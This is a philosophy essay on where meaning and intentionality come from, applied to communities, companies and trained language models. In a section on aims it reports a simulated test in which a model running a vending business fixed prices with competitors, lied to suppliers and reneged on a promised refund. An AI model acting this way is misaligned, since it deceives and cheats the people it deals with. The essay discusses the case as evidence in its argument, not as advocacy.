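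Chess alone can't explain how a sentence comes to be about something, because a rook isn't about anything. In his 1981 essay, Haugeland used chess as an example of a game whose pieces have no meaning. In some sets every pawn is a different figurine, but all of them are pawns because the rules treat them alike. The game is also self-contained, so a fire in the building doesn't affect the position on the board, though it does affect whether someone should say "the building is on fire". A theory that explains meaning by norms therefore has to specify which norms make a sentence about something.

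### Brandom's scorekeepers

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Robert Brandom argues that meaning comes from a community's norms for making claims and giving reasons. He compares a person who reports that something is red with a parrot that squawks "that's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be just as reliable, but only the person knows that a red thing is coloured and not green, and only she can use her report as a reason for something else.

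Suppose Ana tells Ben that the ford is safe to cross. Ben now counts her as committed to other claims, such as that the river isn't in flood. He can ask how she knows. If she has just crossed it, she is entitled to her claim, and Ben may repeat it to others and refer them to her if they challenge him. If she was guessing, they both lose their entitlement. Speakers keep track of what they and others are committed and entitled to, which Brandom calls keeping score. The content of "the ford is safe" depends on what entitles people to say it and what they commit themselves to by saying it.

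Unlike chess, the practice is connected to rivers, because some of its moves begin with perception and others end in action. People who have learned to recognise a flood can report one without inferring it from anything else, and someone who agrees that the ford is unsafe is expected to stay out of the water.

For Brandom, original intentionality belongs to linguistic communities. A speaker's claims get their content from how she and others treat them, so her intentionality is in a sense derivative, but it comes from other members of her own community. Simpler systems get theirs from interpreters. When someone says that a dog believes there is a bone under the tree, the dog's digging makes this a good description, but the speaker's language supplies the belief's exact content. Brandom thinks Dennett's approach works well for such cases, but he objects that it is incomplete, because the interpreter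 must already have contentful attitudes, which also need explaining.

This view gives the dog little credit. The dog will dig in the right place whether or not anyone is there to describe it, and if someone has moved the bone, the dog has made some kind of mistake. Brandom can accept that the dog's behaviour is reliable and useful to it, and deny only that it has a belief with the content of a sentence. That makes his view more plausible, but it leaves room for a less demanding kind of intentionality that doesn't come from a community.

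### From working symbols to responsibility

Haugeland's views on what a machine would need changed over more than twenty years, and he did not always think it would need a community.

In *Understanding Natural Language* (1979), Haugeland argued that computers could not understand ordinary stories because they "don't give a damn". Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a set of course notes on the paper, repeats his story about a friend who kept a tame white rat. A dog frightened the rat, and it ran so far up the leg of her jeans that any movement might have crushed it. She "very sheepishly" let down her jeans and pulled it out, to applause from passers-by. A translator into German would have to choose among several words for "sheepish", some of which suggest stupidity and others bashfulness. Haugeland thought that only a translator who appreciated her embarrassment could choose correctly,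 and that only a being whose sense of itself could be damaged by experiences could appreciate embarrassment.

This was wrong as a prediction about translation. Language models now choose the right German word easily, without having been given a sense of shame. But the argument also claims that understanding requires something to matter to the one who understands, and the models' success doesn't refute that. By Haugeland's own later classification, this is a "hollow shell" argument, because it would apply to a machine however well it translated.

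The 1981 essay is more favourable to machines. Haugeland holds there that an interpretation of a machine's symbols is acceptable if the machine's outputs consistently make sense, given its inputs and its other outputs. For arithmetic, true outputs are enough. A machine that takes part in conversation should also draw obvious conclusions from what it has accepted and tend to remove contradictions. If it has sensors, the symbols they produce should fit what is there, so a symbol that appears whenever a rabbit runs past can't mean that there is a flaming giraffe. If it is asked for the capital of Illinois, it can sensibly answer "Springfield", "I don't know" or even "Chicago", but a remark about mustard wouldn't make sense. It also shouldn't regularly make promises it can't keep or offer to sell the planet Mars.

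John Haugeland's 1985 book, *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea*, connected original meaning with the activity of symbols. Ink on a page is inert, but the symbols in a working system act on one another in ways that suit their meanings. On this account, a machine might have original meaning without belonging to any community if its symbols were active and versatile enough.

These conditions don't require the machine to regard its own mistakes in any particular way. A chess computer of the type he had in mind never makes an illegal move only because its mechanism doesn't produce any. If someone moved a rook diagonally against an old program that didn't check its opponent's moves, the program would continue from the new position, whereas a human player would protest that this wasn't chess.

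The conformists do protest, but *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* explains why Haugeland came to think that conformity was not enough either. If one person's habits alone determined how to use a word, almost nothing she did could count as misusing it. Appealing to the community solves this, because her use can then differ from everyone else's. But the same problem arises for the community as a whole, and Haugeland thought any theory of objectivity had a "fatal flaw" if it could not make sense of everyone being consistently wrong.

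Eighteenth-century chemists widely agreed that things release a substance called phlogiston when they burn. A chemist who said so was following the norms of the field, but there is no phlogiston. If correctness were just a matter of what the community accepted, the chemists could have changed their minds but could not have discovered that they had been wrong.

In a late essay, "Authentic Intentionality", Haugeland therefore requires more of thinkers: they must treat what they say as answerable to the things they are talking about. They must uphold the standards they share with others, but be ready to revise or abandon those standards if the things don't fit them. A chemist who finds that burnt metal has gained weight, when her theory predicts a loss, first checks the scales. If the result persists, she may question the accepted way of doing the experiment and finally the theory. Haugeland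 thinks she must take responsibility for her standards herself and can't leave it to the community.

Few people do this for most of what they believe. Someone who has never questioned the calendar still has beliefs about Tuesday. So the requirement is more plausible if it applies to a person's general capacities, or to the practice she belongs to, than if it applies to each of her beliefs. Nor is it obvious why only a human being could meet it. Haugeland still doubted that computers could, because nothing matters to them.

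### Does correcting someone already require thought?

The most serious objection to treating communities as the first source of meaning is that it seems circular. A chess player who protests when her opponent moves a rook diagonally apparently believes that it moved diagonally and wants him to put it back. Ben can't hold Ana to her claim about the ford unless he understands it. If people need attitudes that already have content in order to enforce a norm, norms can't be the source of content.

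Veit reports a version of this problem from Daniel Hutto and Glenda Satne, who call it an "essential tension" in neo-pragmatism. Taking part in social practices requires intelligence, intelligence requires intentionality, and intentionality requires content. So creatures would need content before they could join the practices that are supposed to give it to them. Children, for example, have to be intelligent enough to learn a language before they have one.

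Brandom begins his answer with an argument from Wittgenstein. If people could follow a rule only by consulting another rule for applying it, they would need a third rule for applying the second, and so on, and nobody could ever start. So people must be able to do some things correctly or incorrectly without a rule in mind. Brandom infers that norms exist in practice before anyone states them.

He illustrates this with an early human tribe whose members may enter a certain hut only if they show a leaf from a particular tree. The others beat anyone who goes in without a leaf. They can treat the leaf as a permit without having a word for "permission" or thinking about permission. In a more complicated tribe, the offender might instead lose permission to attend the weekly festival, so that one norm enforces another.

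The example shows that there can be norms without explicit rules, which is an advance. I don't think it shows that there can be norms without any intentionality, because the tribe must at least notice whether someone is holding a leaf and connect the beating with the lack of one. And if beating people is enough to make a norm, it is hard to see why wolves that snap at a rough pup don't have norms too. Brandom would say that it isn't enough, because a beating can itself be undeserved, and that norms can't be explained entirely by what people are disposed to punish. That preserves the difference between what is correct and what the tribe happens to enforce, but he then explains norms only by other norms and doesn't explain how the first ones arose.

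David Papineau doubts that norms have this role. His half of *Normativity and Judgement* (Papineau and Tanney 1999) argues that the norms of judgement come from moral or personal values, particularly the value people place on truth. On this view, if the river is in flood, we ought to believe that it is for the same sort of reason that we ought to do other worthwhile things. If he is right, a belief must have content before these norms can apply to it, since without content it couldn't be true. A supporter of Brandom would have to show that having any belief at all depends on norms other than those about which beliefs are worth having.

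### Intentionality before content

One way out of the circle is to say that people need one kind of intentionality to have social practices, and that those practices produce another kind. Beasley, in *Pragmatism About Content Through Pluralism About Intentionality*, keeps the claim that linguistic practices constitute intentional relations but denies that this is a theory of intentionality in general. He also wants to drop the distinction between original and derived intentionality, which treats intentionality as a single thing with a single source.

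In a more detailed proposal from 2015, Hutto and Satne reject the last step of the tension, that intentionality requires content. A frog's snapping is directed at flies because of what helped its ancestors survive, but on their view the frog doesn't represent anything as a fly and has no states that are true or false. Animals and infants can have enough of this directedness to attend to one another, imitate and respond to correction, but content appears only once they take part in established practices, above all language.

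The proposal gives each of Haugeland's bases a role. The biological theories explain directedness, which doesn't require settling whether the frog means "fly" or "small dark thing". Social norms then explain claims that can be true or false. Hutto and Satne require any such explanation to avoid presupposing content and to use only processes that scientists recognise.

If this works, the "hold" mark in the last section would be directed at rotten fruit but have no content, much like the frog's signal. A child who looks where her mother points has directedness, but it is hard to say, without mentioning content, what more she needs in order to claim that the cat is out. Hutto and Satne have shown that the circle isn't inevitable, but they haven't explained how anyone got out of it.

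Their article drew fifteen replies. Veit counts three that doubted that anyone would succeed in explaining content scientifically, and he shares the doubt. He asks why three strategies that failed separately should succeed together. Alex Rosenberg, who wrote one of the sceptical replies, accepts one point from each strategy. He agrees that if there were any content it would have to begin in the mind, that ascribing beliefs is a handy way to predict behaviour, and that language is what makes thoughts seem to have content, but he concludes that nothing has content.

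Veit recalls that Dennett compared Rosenberg to the scientist who supposedly proved that bees can't fly. Veit answers that a naturalist shouldn't assume that science can explain something just because it seems obvious. That is reasonable, but the case for content doesn't rest only on how obvious it seems. If a woman misreads "19.00" as nine o'clock and arrives two hours late for a boat, her belief that the boat left at nine explains when she arrived. Rosenberg expects neuroscience to provide better explanations eventually, but until it does, he is asking people to give up ones that work.

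Veit also distinguishes this view from Paul and Patricia Churchland's better-known view, which denies that there are beliefs but needn't deny that public language has content. Their position has an odd consequence for the objection to corporate agency. If sentences have content and thoughts don't, a company's published accounts could be about last year's sales even if no accountant had ever had a belief about them.

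### Borrowing from a community

A community can be the source of meaning without being an agent. Stoutland (2008), in *The Ontology of Social Agency*, notes that groups such as companies and parliaments typically have structures of authority that let certain people decide and speak for the group. French speakers have no such structures. The Académie française can recommend *courriel* for "email", but it can't commit anyone to using it, and many people still say *mail*. French speakers as a whole don't pursue any aim, and no one could ask them to account for how French expresses "thirsty".

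Brandom warns against treating the community as a large person who approves and disapproves. On his account the individual members do all the assessing, and the community consists in their assessing one another. Even the bureau that defines the metre can only announce a standard, and people then have to hold one another to it. So his theory doesn't imply that a group has a mind, and the claim that meaning is social isn't by itself a reason to believe in corporate agents.

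The theory weakens the second step of the objection, that content is a thing's own only if it is original. Tyler Burge's best-known example, from 1979, shows how far an individual's beliefs may depend on other people. A man who has arthritis in several joints comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis affects only joints. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body and history, in a community where people also use the word "arthritis" for pains in the thigh. There his belief would have been true, and so a different belief, although nothing inside him was different.

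Philosophers disagree about how to describe the case of the man who only half understands a word. If Burge is right, what the man believes consists partly in how other people use that word. The belief depends constitutively on their usage, but it still seems to be his. The worry is certainly his, and he is the one who goes to the doctor. Stoutland remarks that Burge, despite his emphasis on society, takes it for granted that beliefs belong to individual people.

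A defender of the objection can't then exclude companies merely because their content depends constitutively on others. He can instead ask whether a company or a machine participates in the practice that gives words their meaning or only has things said about it. The man with arthritis participates, because he uses the word "arthritis", accepts correction and corrects other people. The two-bitser doesn't, and its owners alone decide what counts as a mistake.

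### Holding a company to its word

Companies look like participants in a community of speakers. Suppose Island Ferries' timetable lists the last boat at nine o'clock, but the boat leaves at ten to nine, and a couple who arrive in between have to pay for a hotel. They demand the money from the company and do not think of asking the clerk who typed the timetable, who may have left years ago. The company can pay, point to the words "weather permitting" on the timetable, or print a correction. It also holds others to what they have said, for example by refusing a boatyard's bill that is higher than the yard's quote.

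Stoutland's point about authority helps explain this. When the president of a university speaks in that role, the university has made a statement, even if the president privately disagrees with it. Stoutland also mentions that the Minneapolis School Board once appointed a company as superintendent of its schools. The board interviewed the company's president but made it clear that the job would go to the company, not to him. If he had resigned the next day, the company would still have been bound by whatever it had agreed to do.

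So the commitments are the company's, in the sense that they go on its score and nobody else's, but the company may not keep score itself. A clerk reads the boatyard's bill, notices that it is higher than the quotation and writes to complain. Ludwig would say that she acts as the company's proxy and does the understanding herself. On Brandom's account, her understanding of the bill is a skill in a practice that she learned from others, so she is not the original source of what the bill means. But she still has the skill, and a defender of the objection can insist that any participant must have it too, whereas the company has it only by employing her.

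How far companies have shaped the practice also matters. Buyers and sellers use the term "free on board" to settle who pays if a cargo is lost, and most of the parties whose contracts and lawsuits gave the term its present meaning have been firms. The lawyers and merchants who did the arguing were arguing about what the firms were committed to. Stoutland adds that people can found a company by declaration only if there are already groups that nobody founded that way. Companies therefore joined a practice that individuals had started, as every child does.

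Haugeland's later standard is harder to meet. Suppose Island Ferries counts a boat as on time if it leaves within ten minutes of the timetable. By this measure 97% of its sailings are punctual, but passengers keep missing the last train on the mainland. A company that only followed its norms would reply that the boats were on time. If it noticed that its figures no longer measured what it wanted to know, and began to count arrivals instead, it would have criticised its own standard because of how things were in the world. Organisations sometimes do this, but usually a particular person has to point out the problem, and the company may well ignore her.

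People don't currently give most machines this standing. If the departure board at a station shows the wrong platform, passengers blame the railway. They may stop trusting the board, but they don't think it owes them an explanation, and the board is unaffected by whether they trust it. A ship's depth sounder would come closer if it could withdraw earlier readings that later ones showed to be wrong, report that the chart was out of date, and give its reasons when the navigator challenged it. On Brandom's account, the main question would be whether the navigator was right to treat it as committed to its claims, which would depend on how well it could keep track of what followed from its claims and hers. Haugeland would also ask whether it cared about being wrong. A company can go bankrupt, although it is the owners and staff who mind. The depth sounder could be lost with the ship, but it would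 not register this as a loss unless someone had built it to do so.

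## A trained language model

A language model can already do much of what the depth sounder would have to do. It can give reasons for its statements, withdraw them when someone points out an error, and object to what the other person has said. People who dispute whether this involves real intentionality often conflate whether the sentences a model produces mean anything, whether its internal states represent anything, and whether it has aims. These questions could have different answers. For example, a photocopied letter is meaningful even though nothing in the photocopier represents what the letter is about, and frogs don't produce sentences, but a frog's visual signal may still represent a fly.

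### From text to rewards

A language model is a long series of calculations. Its developers choose the general design, but not the values of the weights, the numbers that determine the results. Large models have more than a hundred billion weights, which start out random.

In the first stage of training, software splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called a vector. Suppose the text reads "The ferry was about to leave, so we had to run". The model receives everything before "run" and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. If it gives "run" only 2%, an automatic procedure works out how each of the model's weights affected the result and adjusts them all slightly to make "run" a little more probable in that context. The procedure repeats this over hundreds of billions of words.

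The next word depends on grammar, meaning and subject matter, so weights that track these reduce prediction error. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, describes an early example from 2013. In the vectors that one small network learned, the step from "man" to "woman" had about the same length and direction as the step from "king" to "queen", although nobody had marked any word as masculine or feminine. Researchers later found that the internal states of a model called BERT carry information about parts of speech and about which expressions refer to the same thing. They had to train additional networks to find it, because nobody had put it there deliberately.

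The next stage uses rewards, and *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière 2023) describes a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model produces several answers to the same prompt, and workers rank them by criteria such as helpfulness and truthfulness. A second network learns to predict these rankings, and the developers then adjust the model's weights so that its answers score higher with this network. The workers see only the answers, but training strengthens any internal pattern that helps produce the answers they prefer, whether or not anyone knows the pattern exists.

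In older programs such as SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd developed in 1968 to move virtual blocks around, the programmer decided which symbol stood for a block and which for the colour red. Millions of people wrote a language model's training text, so the model depends causally on far more people than SHRDLU did, but nobody decides that a particular pattern in its vectors will stand for Paris.

### Do the sentences mean anything?

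If ants crawling across the sand happened to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", they wouldn't have said anything about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that a model's sentences are no more meaningful than the ants' trail, because words have a meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions, and models lack those intentions.

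Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first claim with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still call her statement false. If so, her intention settled what she said, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret her differently. They extend this argument to all words, because any string of letters could belong to many possible languages. In Canada a "boot" is footwear, but in Britain it can also be the luggage space in a car, so a speaker's intention has to determine which variety of English she is using.

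These intentions can be implicit, so Sita needn't think about linguistic conventions. It is enough that she has a concept of the animal and that a thought containing this concept explains why she says "bat".

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons why models lack even implicit intentions. Software divides the text into tokens by how often strings of letters occur, so the tokens may not be units of meaning. They also say that "bat" receives the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. In their example, Sita is asked how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, remembers that the F train goes there, and says so. A model answering the same question calculates which tokens are likely to come next and, they claim, has no memories of Jackson Heights to consult.

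The point about "bat" holds only at the start of the process. Grindrod explains that a transformer, the design behind all the leading models, repeatedly replaces each word's vector with a new one that depends on the surrounding words. After a few such steps, "bat" in a sentence about caves has a different vector from "bat" in a sentence about cricket. It doesn't follow that the model has two concepts. But on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own account, an implicit intention is an internal representation that explains what the speaker says. So to show that the outputs are meaningless, they must also show that the model's inner states represent nothing, or at least nothing of the right kind.

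Other philosophers think a word's history can explain most of what Hattiangadi and Schoubye use intentions to explain. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine that Luke has read just one sentence about Peano, which says that he proved arithmetic incomplete. In fact Kurt Gödel proved it. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel, even though the only substantial thing he believes about "Peano" is true of Gödel. His word refers to Peano because of its history in the community he got it from. A model that learns the name from the same sentence gets a word with the same history.

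Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a model's lack of contact with the world doesn't prevent it from referring. They leave open whether a model belongs to the community of speakers, and whether it can have even a slight, unreflective intention to use words as that community does. They imagine Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the world only through text on a screen. Most people would accept that Izzy can refer to Peano. But Izzy is human, so readers will assume that he has intentions. His case shows that isolation doesn't prevent reference, but not that reference is possible without intentions.

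Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with an example from Saul Kripke. If someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark, he isn't talking about the emperor when he calls the animal, although he got the word from people who were. So the word's history isn't enough to settle whom or what he is talking about. This is right about the aardvark, but its owner broke with the earlier use. A model that keeps producing "Napoleon" in sentences about Waterloo has made no such break. Perhaps a speaker needs a special intention to leave an existing practice but not to continue it.

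In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever explain reference without appealing to intentions. They propose that a system can refer to whatever object is the main causal source of a body of information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If most of the training text containing the name came from reports about the boxer, a model that told a customer who was also called Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer, which would be absurd. The objection succeeds only if a name has the same source every time the model uses it. Grindrod mentions a proposal by Michaelson that later events, such as how a conversation continues, can help determine what a word referred to. If the customer replies by disputing the score, for example, the conversation is clearly about him.

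Grindrod argues that people have been applying the wrong theories. The question is whether a language model uses words meaningfully, so we should apply theories of language rather than theories of how thoughts get their content, which may well exclude models. Theories of language usually let a speaker rely on a system that already has meaning. One such theory comes from Gareth Evans, who distinguished producers of a naming practice from its consumers. People who knew Aristotle were producers, because they could add to what the community knew about him from their own dealings with him. Everyone alive today is a consumer who can only draw on that information, but we still refer to Aristotle. Grindrod suggests that a model is a consumer of every name it uses. Evans required speakers to intend to join a naming practice, but Grindrod drops that requirement.

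He also applies Ruth Millikan's theory of language, on which a word gets its meaning from the function that has kept people repeating it. The ants' trail is meaningless because the function of the words doesn't help explain why the ants traced them. That function does help explain why a model produces its words, since training made the model sensitive to the circumstances in which people had used them. A program that simply picks the word that most often follows the previous one would hardly meet this condition.

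Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare a model's output to a photocopy and think that it inherits meaning because models are sensitive to whether text is intelligible. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue against this claim about sensitivity. Suppose that the people who wrote the training text spoke English*, a language with the same sentences as English but very different meanings. The model would end up with the same weights and produce the same outputs. They conclude that the model is sensitive only to patterns that happen to accompany meaning.

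The text probably could not stay the same, though. People write "umbrella" near "rain" because they use umbrellas when it rains. If "rain" meant cheese and nothing else changed, the patterns would be different. Keeping them the same would require changing the meanings of most other words, and probably the world too. Even if someone could construct such a case, Mandelkern and Linzen could accept it. They think that two communities can share all the same beliefs and still mean different things by "water" if the liquid in their rivers is different. In the same way, the model trained on English* would produce sentences of English*.

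Grindrod's argument seems stronger, but it gives a model's sentences only derived meaning, like that of the French sentence about thirst. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the sentences have not even derived meaning but an "ersatz" one, which readers give them by pretending that a competent speaker wrote them, much as the gardener calls his lawn thirsty. On either view, the sentences don't show that the model has content of its own, so whether it does depends on its inner states.

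### What training selects

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some of these states refer to things regardless of how anyone interprets them, though they don't claim that models understand anything. Following mainstream theories of representation, they require that a state carry information about the thing it refers to, and that learning or selection have favoured the state because it carries that information.

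Text meets the first condition indirectly, because the people who write it live in the world and describe it. For example, researchers have predicted the coordinates of cities from models' internal states better than chance. Such a state is connected to a city through other people's writing, but most of us are connected to enriched uranium in the same way and can still think about it.

The second condition is harder to meet, because in the first stage of training the standard of correctness is the text itself. If a thousand web pages contain the false claim that lemmings throw themselves off cliffs, a model that repeats the claim has predicted correctly. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that rewards for truthful answers change this, because a state that survives training because it helped to produce true answers about lemmings has the function of carrying information about them. The model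 then misrepresents lemmings when that state leads to a false answer.

But the workers reward answers they believe, whether or not the answers are true. If they all believe the story about lemmings, training will favour the states that produce it. Perhaps the function of those states is to match the workers' opinions, in which case the model made no mistake. This is the coin tester's problem again, with a popular falsehood in place of the slug. The problem is less serious when the reward depends on what happens, such as whether a robot arm picks up a cup. In a blog post about the published version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to recent robot models whose training combines images, language and movement. Some of these models' states persist because they helped the robot to change its surroundings in the right way.

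Grindrod objects instead that models could write impressive text before anyone trained them with rewards, so he finds it odd that such a marginal procedure could determine whether they have intentionality. But on a historical theory, a small event can matter a great deal, as when moving the two-bitser to Panama changed what its state meant. Coelho Mollo and Millière also report that training with rewards has become increasingly important since 2023. They suggest, more tentatively, that predicting text may sometimes be enough for intentionality by itself. A model that predicts moves in a board game does better if it keeps track of the board, so training may favour states that track it.

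Training is closer to learning, as Dretske describes it, than to natural selection, because there is usually no population of models that reproduce, only one set of weights that keeps changing. Training also differs from natural selection because people choose the rewards, so one might think that any resulting function comes from their minds.

Dog breeding suggests that shaping a system doesn't give people the power to decide what its states mean. A breeder who wants good trackers decides which dogs have puppies. After many generations, a dog's response to the scent of a hare may owe a lot to the breeder's choices, but he can't make it a response to foxes by changing his mind about what the dogs are for. If training gives a model's states content, the developers likewise can't change that content by changing their minds. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar point when they say that dependence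 on people explains how the states got their content and doesn't show that interpreters supply it. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with them that the connection between representations and things in the world is the one that matters, but argues that their solution leaves the problem unsolved.

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that because models learn so differently from humans, they may track features of the world that don't correspond to any human concept. For example, a state that researchers label "Texas" might represent something that only roughly coincides with Texas.

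### Changing a state to see what it does

Researchers can test what a model's internal state does by altering it. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, using written records of games. The model had no built-in knowledge of the board, but they found that its internal states tracked the positions of the pieces. When they changed those states, the model's predictions also changed.

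In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a similar experiment in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". Inside the model they identified a pattern of activity associated with Texas, although the prompt didn't mention Texas. When they replaced this pattern with the one for California, without changing the prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". The pattern for Georgia produced "Atlanta", and the one for British Columbia produced "Victoria".

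In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey also tested whether a model could report such a change. He recorded the activity associated with a particular word, added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. In about 20% of trials at the most effective setting, Claude Opus 4.1 said it did and named the right concept.

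These experiments answer a standard doubt about such evidence. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, warn that researchers may be able to read information from a model's states that the model doesn't use. In the Dallas experiment, the model clearly used the pattern. The result also makes it unlikely that the model had memorised "Austin" as the answer to questions about Dallas, because when the researchers substituted another region, the same later steps produced that region's capital.

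The experiments show that the pattern has a causal role, but they don't establish what it represents. The model would answer "Sacramento" after the swap whether the pattern represented Texas, the word "Texas", or a type of text in which certain names occur together. Concluding that it represents Texas requires a theory of content, such as Coelho Mollo and Millière's, and evidence about why training produced the pattern. The Dallas experiment provides no such evidence, because it was done on a model that Anthropic had already trained. Similarly, Lindsey's other result suggests that a model can sometimes use information about its own states in its reports, which is a modest form of what Block calls access consciousness. It doesn't show that the model experiences anything, or establish what the reported state was about.

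### Aims that nobody wanted

A model could represent Texas without wanting anything. The best evidence for aims comes from models that act over long periods. In February 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, reported how Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated vending-machine business for a simulated year. Andon Labs had told it to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. The model arranged prices with competitors and lied to suppliers. It also promised a refund to a customer who had asked for one on an expired snack, then decided not to pay it.

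Anthropic trains its models to be honest, so it did not want the model to cheat customers. That doesn't show that the aim of cheating them was the model's own, because whether people want something doesn't determine where its content comes from. A man may have a Chinese tattoo that means something he would hate, and its meaning still comes from Chinese speakers. A daughter may want exactly what her parents hoped she would want, and the aim is still her own.

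The refund case does count against one argument for derived content, that the parts of a manufactured thing have only the functions its designers intended. Nobody at Anthropic designed any part of the model to withhold refunds. Withholding one was not an error like a vending machine accepting a slug, because keeping the customer's money served the goal in the instructions. That goal came from Andon Labs, but an employee whose manager tells her to raise sales can make that goal her own.

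The test of constitutive dependence is more useful here. Suppose everyone at Andon Labs and Anthropic came to believe the model had kept the money to teach customers to check expiry dates. They would then expect it to pay a customer who had checked the date and received the wrong item. If it refused to pay her too, and went on cheating suppliers, they would have to admit they were wrong. So if the model had an aim, their opinion didn't determine what that aim was.

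The model may not have wanted money at all. Freire and colleagues discuss a suggestion by Murray Shanahan and others that we should treat a model's conversation as role-play. The training text contains many descriptions of ruthless traders, and the instructions encouraged the model to play one. On this view, the model wanted money only in the way an actor wants what his character wants. The suggestion is plausible for this test, in which the customers weren't real either. It would be less plausible if the model also cheated in tasks where nobody had mentioned profit, or if it found new ways to protect the balance whenever the testers blocked the old ones.

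Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that models have aims in any sense that matters for responsibility. He argues that moral responsibility requires an agent to be able to commit itself to something and regard its actions as its own, and that this requires intrinsic intentionality. In his view, a model has only derived intentionality, like a thermometer. It calculates probabilities for the next token and samples from them, which he says isn't choosing because the selection is random. His example is a model that says people ought to keep their promises and later defends breaking them, without treating either statement as binding.

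Keshet is right that random selection isn't choice, but few defenders of machine agency say that it is. Developers can also switch the randomness off and have the model always take the most probable token, which doesn't settle whether the model is an agent. Keshet also says that models don't sample their own outputs in training and that their objective concerns only statistical regularities in language. This fits the first stage of training but not the training with rewards, in which the model produces whole answers and the scores for those answers change its weights. Training with rewards doesn't amount to commitment, but through it the consequences of a model's earlier answers shape its later ones, which is not true of a thermometer.

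Freire and colleagues are more cautious, concluding that there is no strong evidence that models have genuine intentionality. They answer Grindrod by pointing out that Millikan's theory is neutral about whether a model uses words intentionally, so even if the theory makes the model's outputs meaningful, it can't justify attributing mental properties to the model. Grindrod could agree, since he makes no claim about the model's mind. Freire and colleagues have less to say against Coelho Mollo and Millière, whose argument is about inner states and also doesn't depend on the model having a mind.

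Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, rejects the distinction between original and derived intentionality for brains and machines alike. He defines the intelligence density of a system as

*I* = log *N* / *C*

where *N* is the number of independent outputs that it can produce and *C* is the length of a complete description of it. A table of single-digit products has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so *I* is log<sub>2</sub> 100 / 700, or roughly 0.01, and a bigger table has an even lower density. A general procedure for multiplication stays the same length however large the numbers are, so *I* grows without limit as the range of problems grows. Choi says that such a system knows its domain, whereas the table has only memorised it. He then identifies intentionality with the existence of a fixed procedure that produces correct and independent outputs across a domain.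 He thinks that current language models have one, because the same weights produce every token.

By this standard, a short multiplication program has intentionality. Searle would regard that as a reason to reject the standard, and Choi accepts that his framework is a rival to Searle's, not a refutation of it. Choi also deliberately leaves out how a system came to have its procedure, so his theory can't be used to determine whether training affects content.

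The most serious problem is that Choi counts outputs as correct only relative to a domain that someone has specified. Choi says ambiguities about meaning disappear once the domain is fixed, but the dispute is about what fixes the domain. If people have to say which reading of the symbols from Haugeland's device is correct, the device's content still depends on those people. If the device's own workings or history can determine the reading, Choi needs to explain how, and that explanation would be a theory of original content.

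## Whether one verdict must cover companies and trained models

Philosophers compared companies with machines long before anyone trained a language model. Peter French argued in 1979 that companies have intentions because their decisions go through an internal decision structure. John Danley replied in 1980 with a paper subtitled *The Case for Anthropological Bigotry*. *Corporate Moral Agency*, a set of lecture slides, outlines his objections. Danley thought that French had changed the meaning of "intend" while claiming to use it in the ordinary way. He argued that a word loose enough to apply to companies could also apply to plants, animals and machines, such as a chess computer.

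Suppose a chess computer gives up a bishop and captures its opponent's queen two moves later. It has a fixed procedure for ranking moves, and the sacrifice serves its standing aim of winning. By the standard that French applied to Gulf Oil's decision to join a cartel, the computer apparently intended to capture the queen.

French could require more of an agent. A company has policies on many subjects, weighs them against one another and sometimes changes them, whereas a chess computer has one aim and can't reconsider it. This answer works well for the machines of 1980 but is less convincing for a language model that sets prices, bargains with suppliers and decides which customers to refund.

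Danley's alternative was to regard a company as a machine. People design, modify and operate the machine, often a few of them for their own benefit, so Danley thought we should direct our concern at those people. This comparison counted against corporate intentions as long as nobody thought machines had intentions. Now that there are machines whose internal states nobody designed, someone can agree that a company is a machine and still ask whether it is the kind that has aims.

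### Social hardware

List uses the comparison to support both cases, arguing that well-organised groups and sophisticated AI systems can both meet his three conditions for agency. He also classifies group agents as a special case of AI, with social rather than electronic hardware. The idea comes from Rohit Parikh, who uses the term "social software" for procedures, such as voting systems, that can be seen as computations carried out by people. For List, agency can run on biological hardware in animals, electronic hardware in robots and social hardware in companies.

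The stadium in Dneprov's story is almost literally a system that runs on people, but only the professor who wrote its program knew what the numbers stood for. So we can't tell where a system's content comes from just by knowing that it runs on people. List also suggests that a responsible company is already an example of responsible AI. That follows from his classification, but it doesn't show whether any electronic system is responsible for anything.

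List needs functionalism to connect companies and trained models, because on that view an electronic system with the right organisation will have beliefs too. If we can successfully interpret something as an agent, he takes that as good evidence that it meets his conditions for agency, but a thing that meets them would do so even if nobody interpreted it. Dennett, by contrast, thinks that being an agent consists in being open to interpretation as one.

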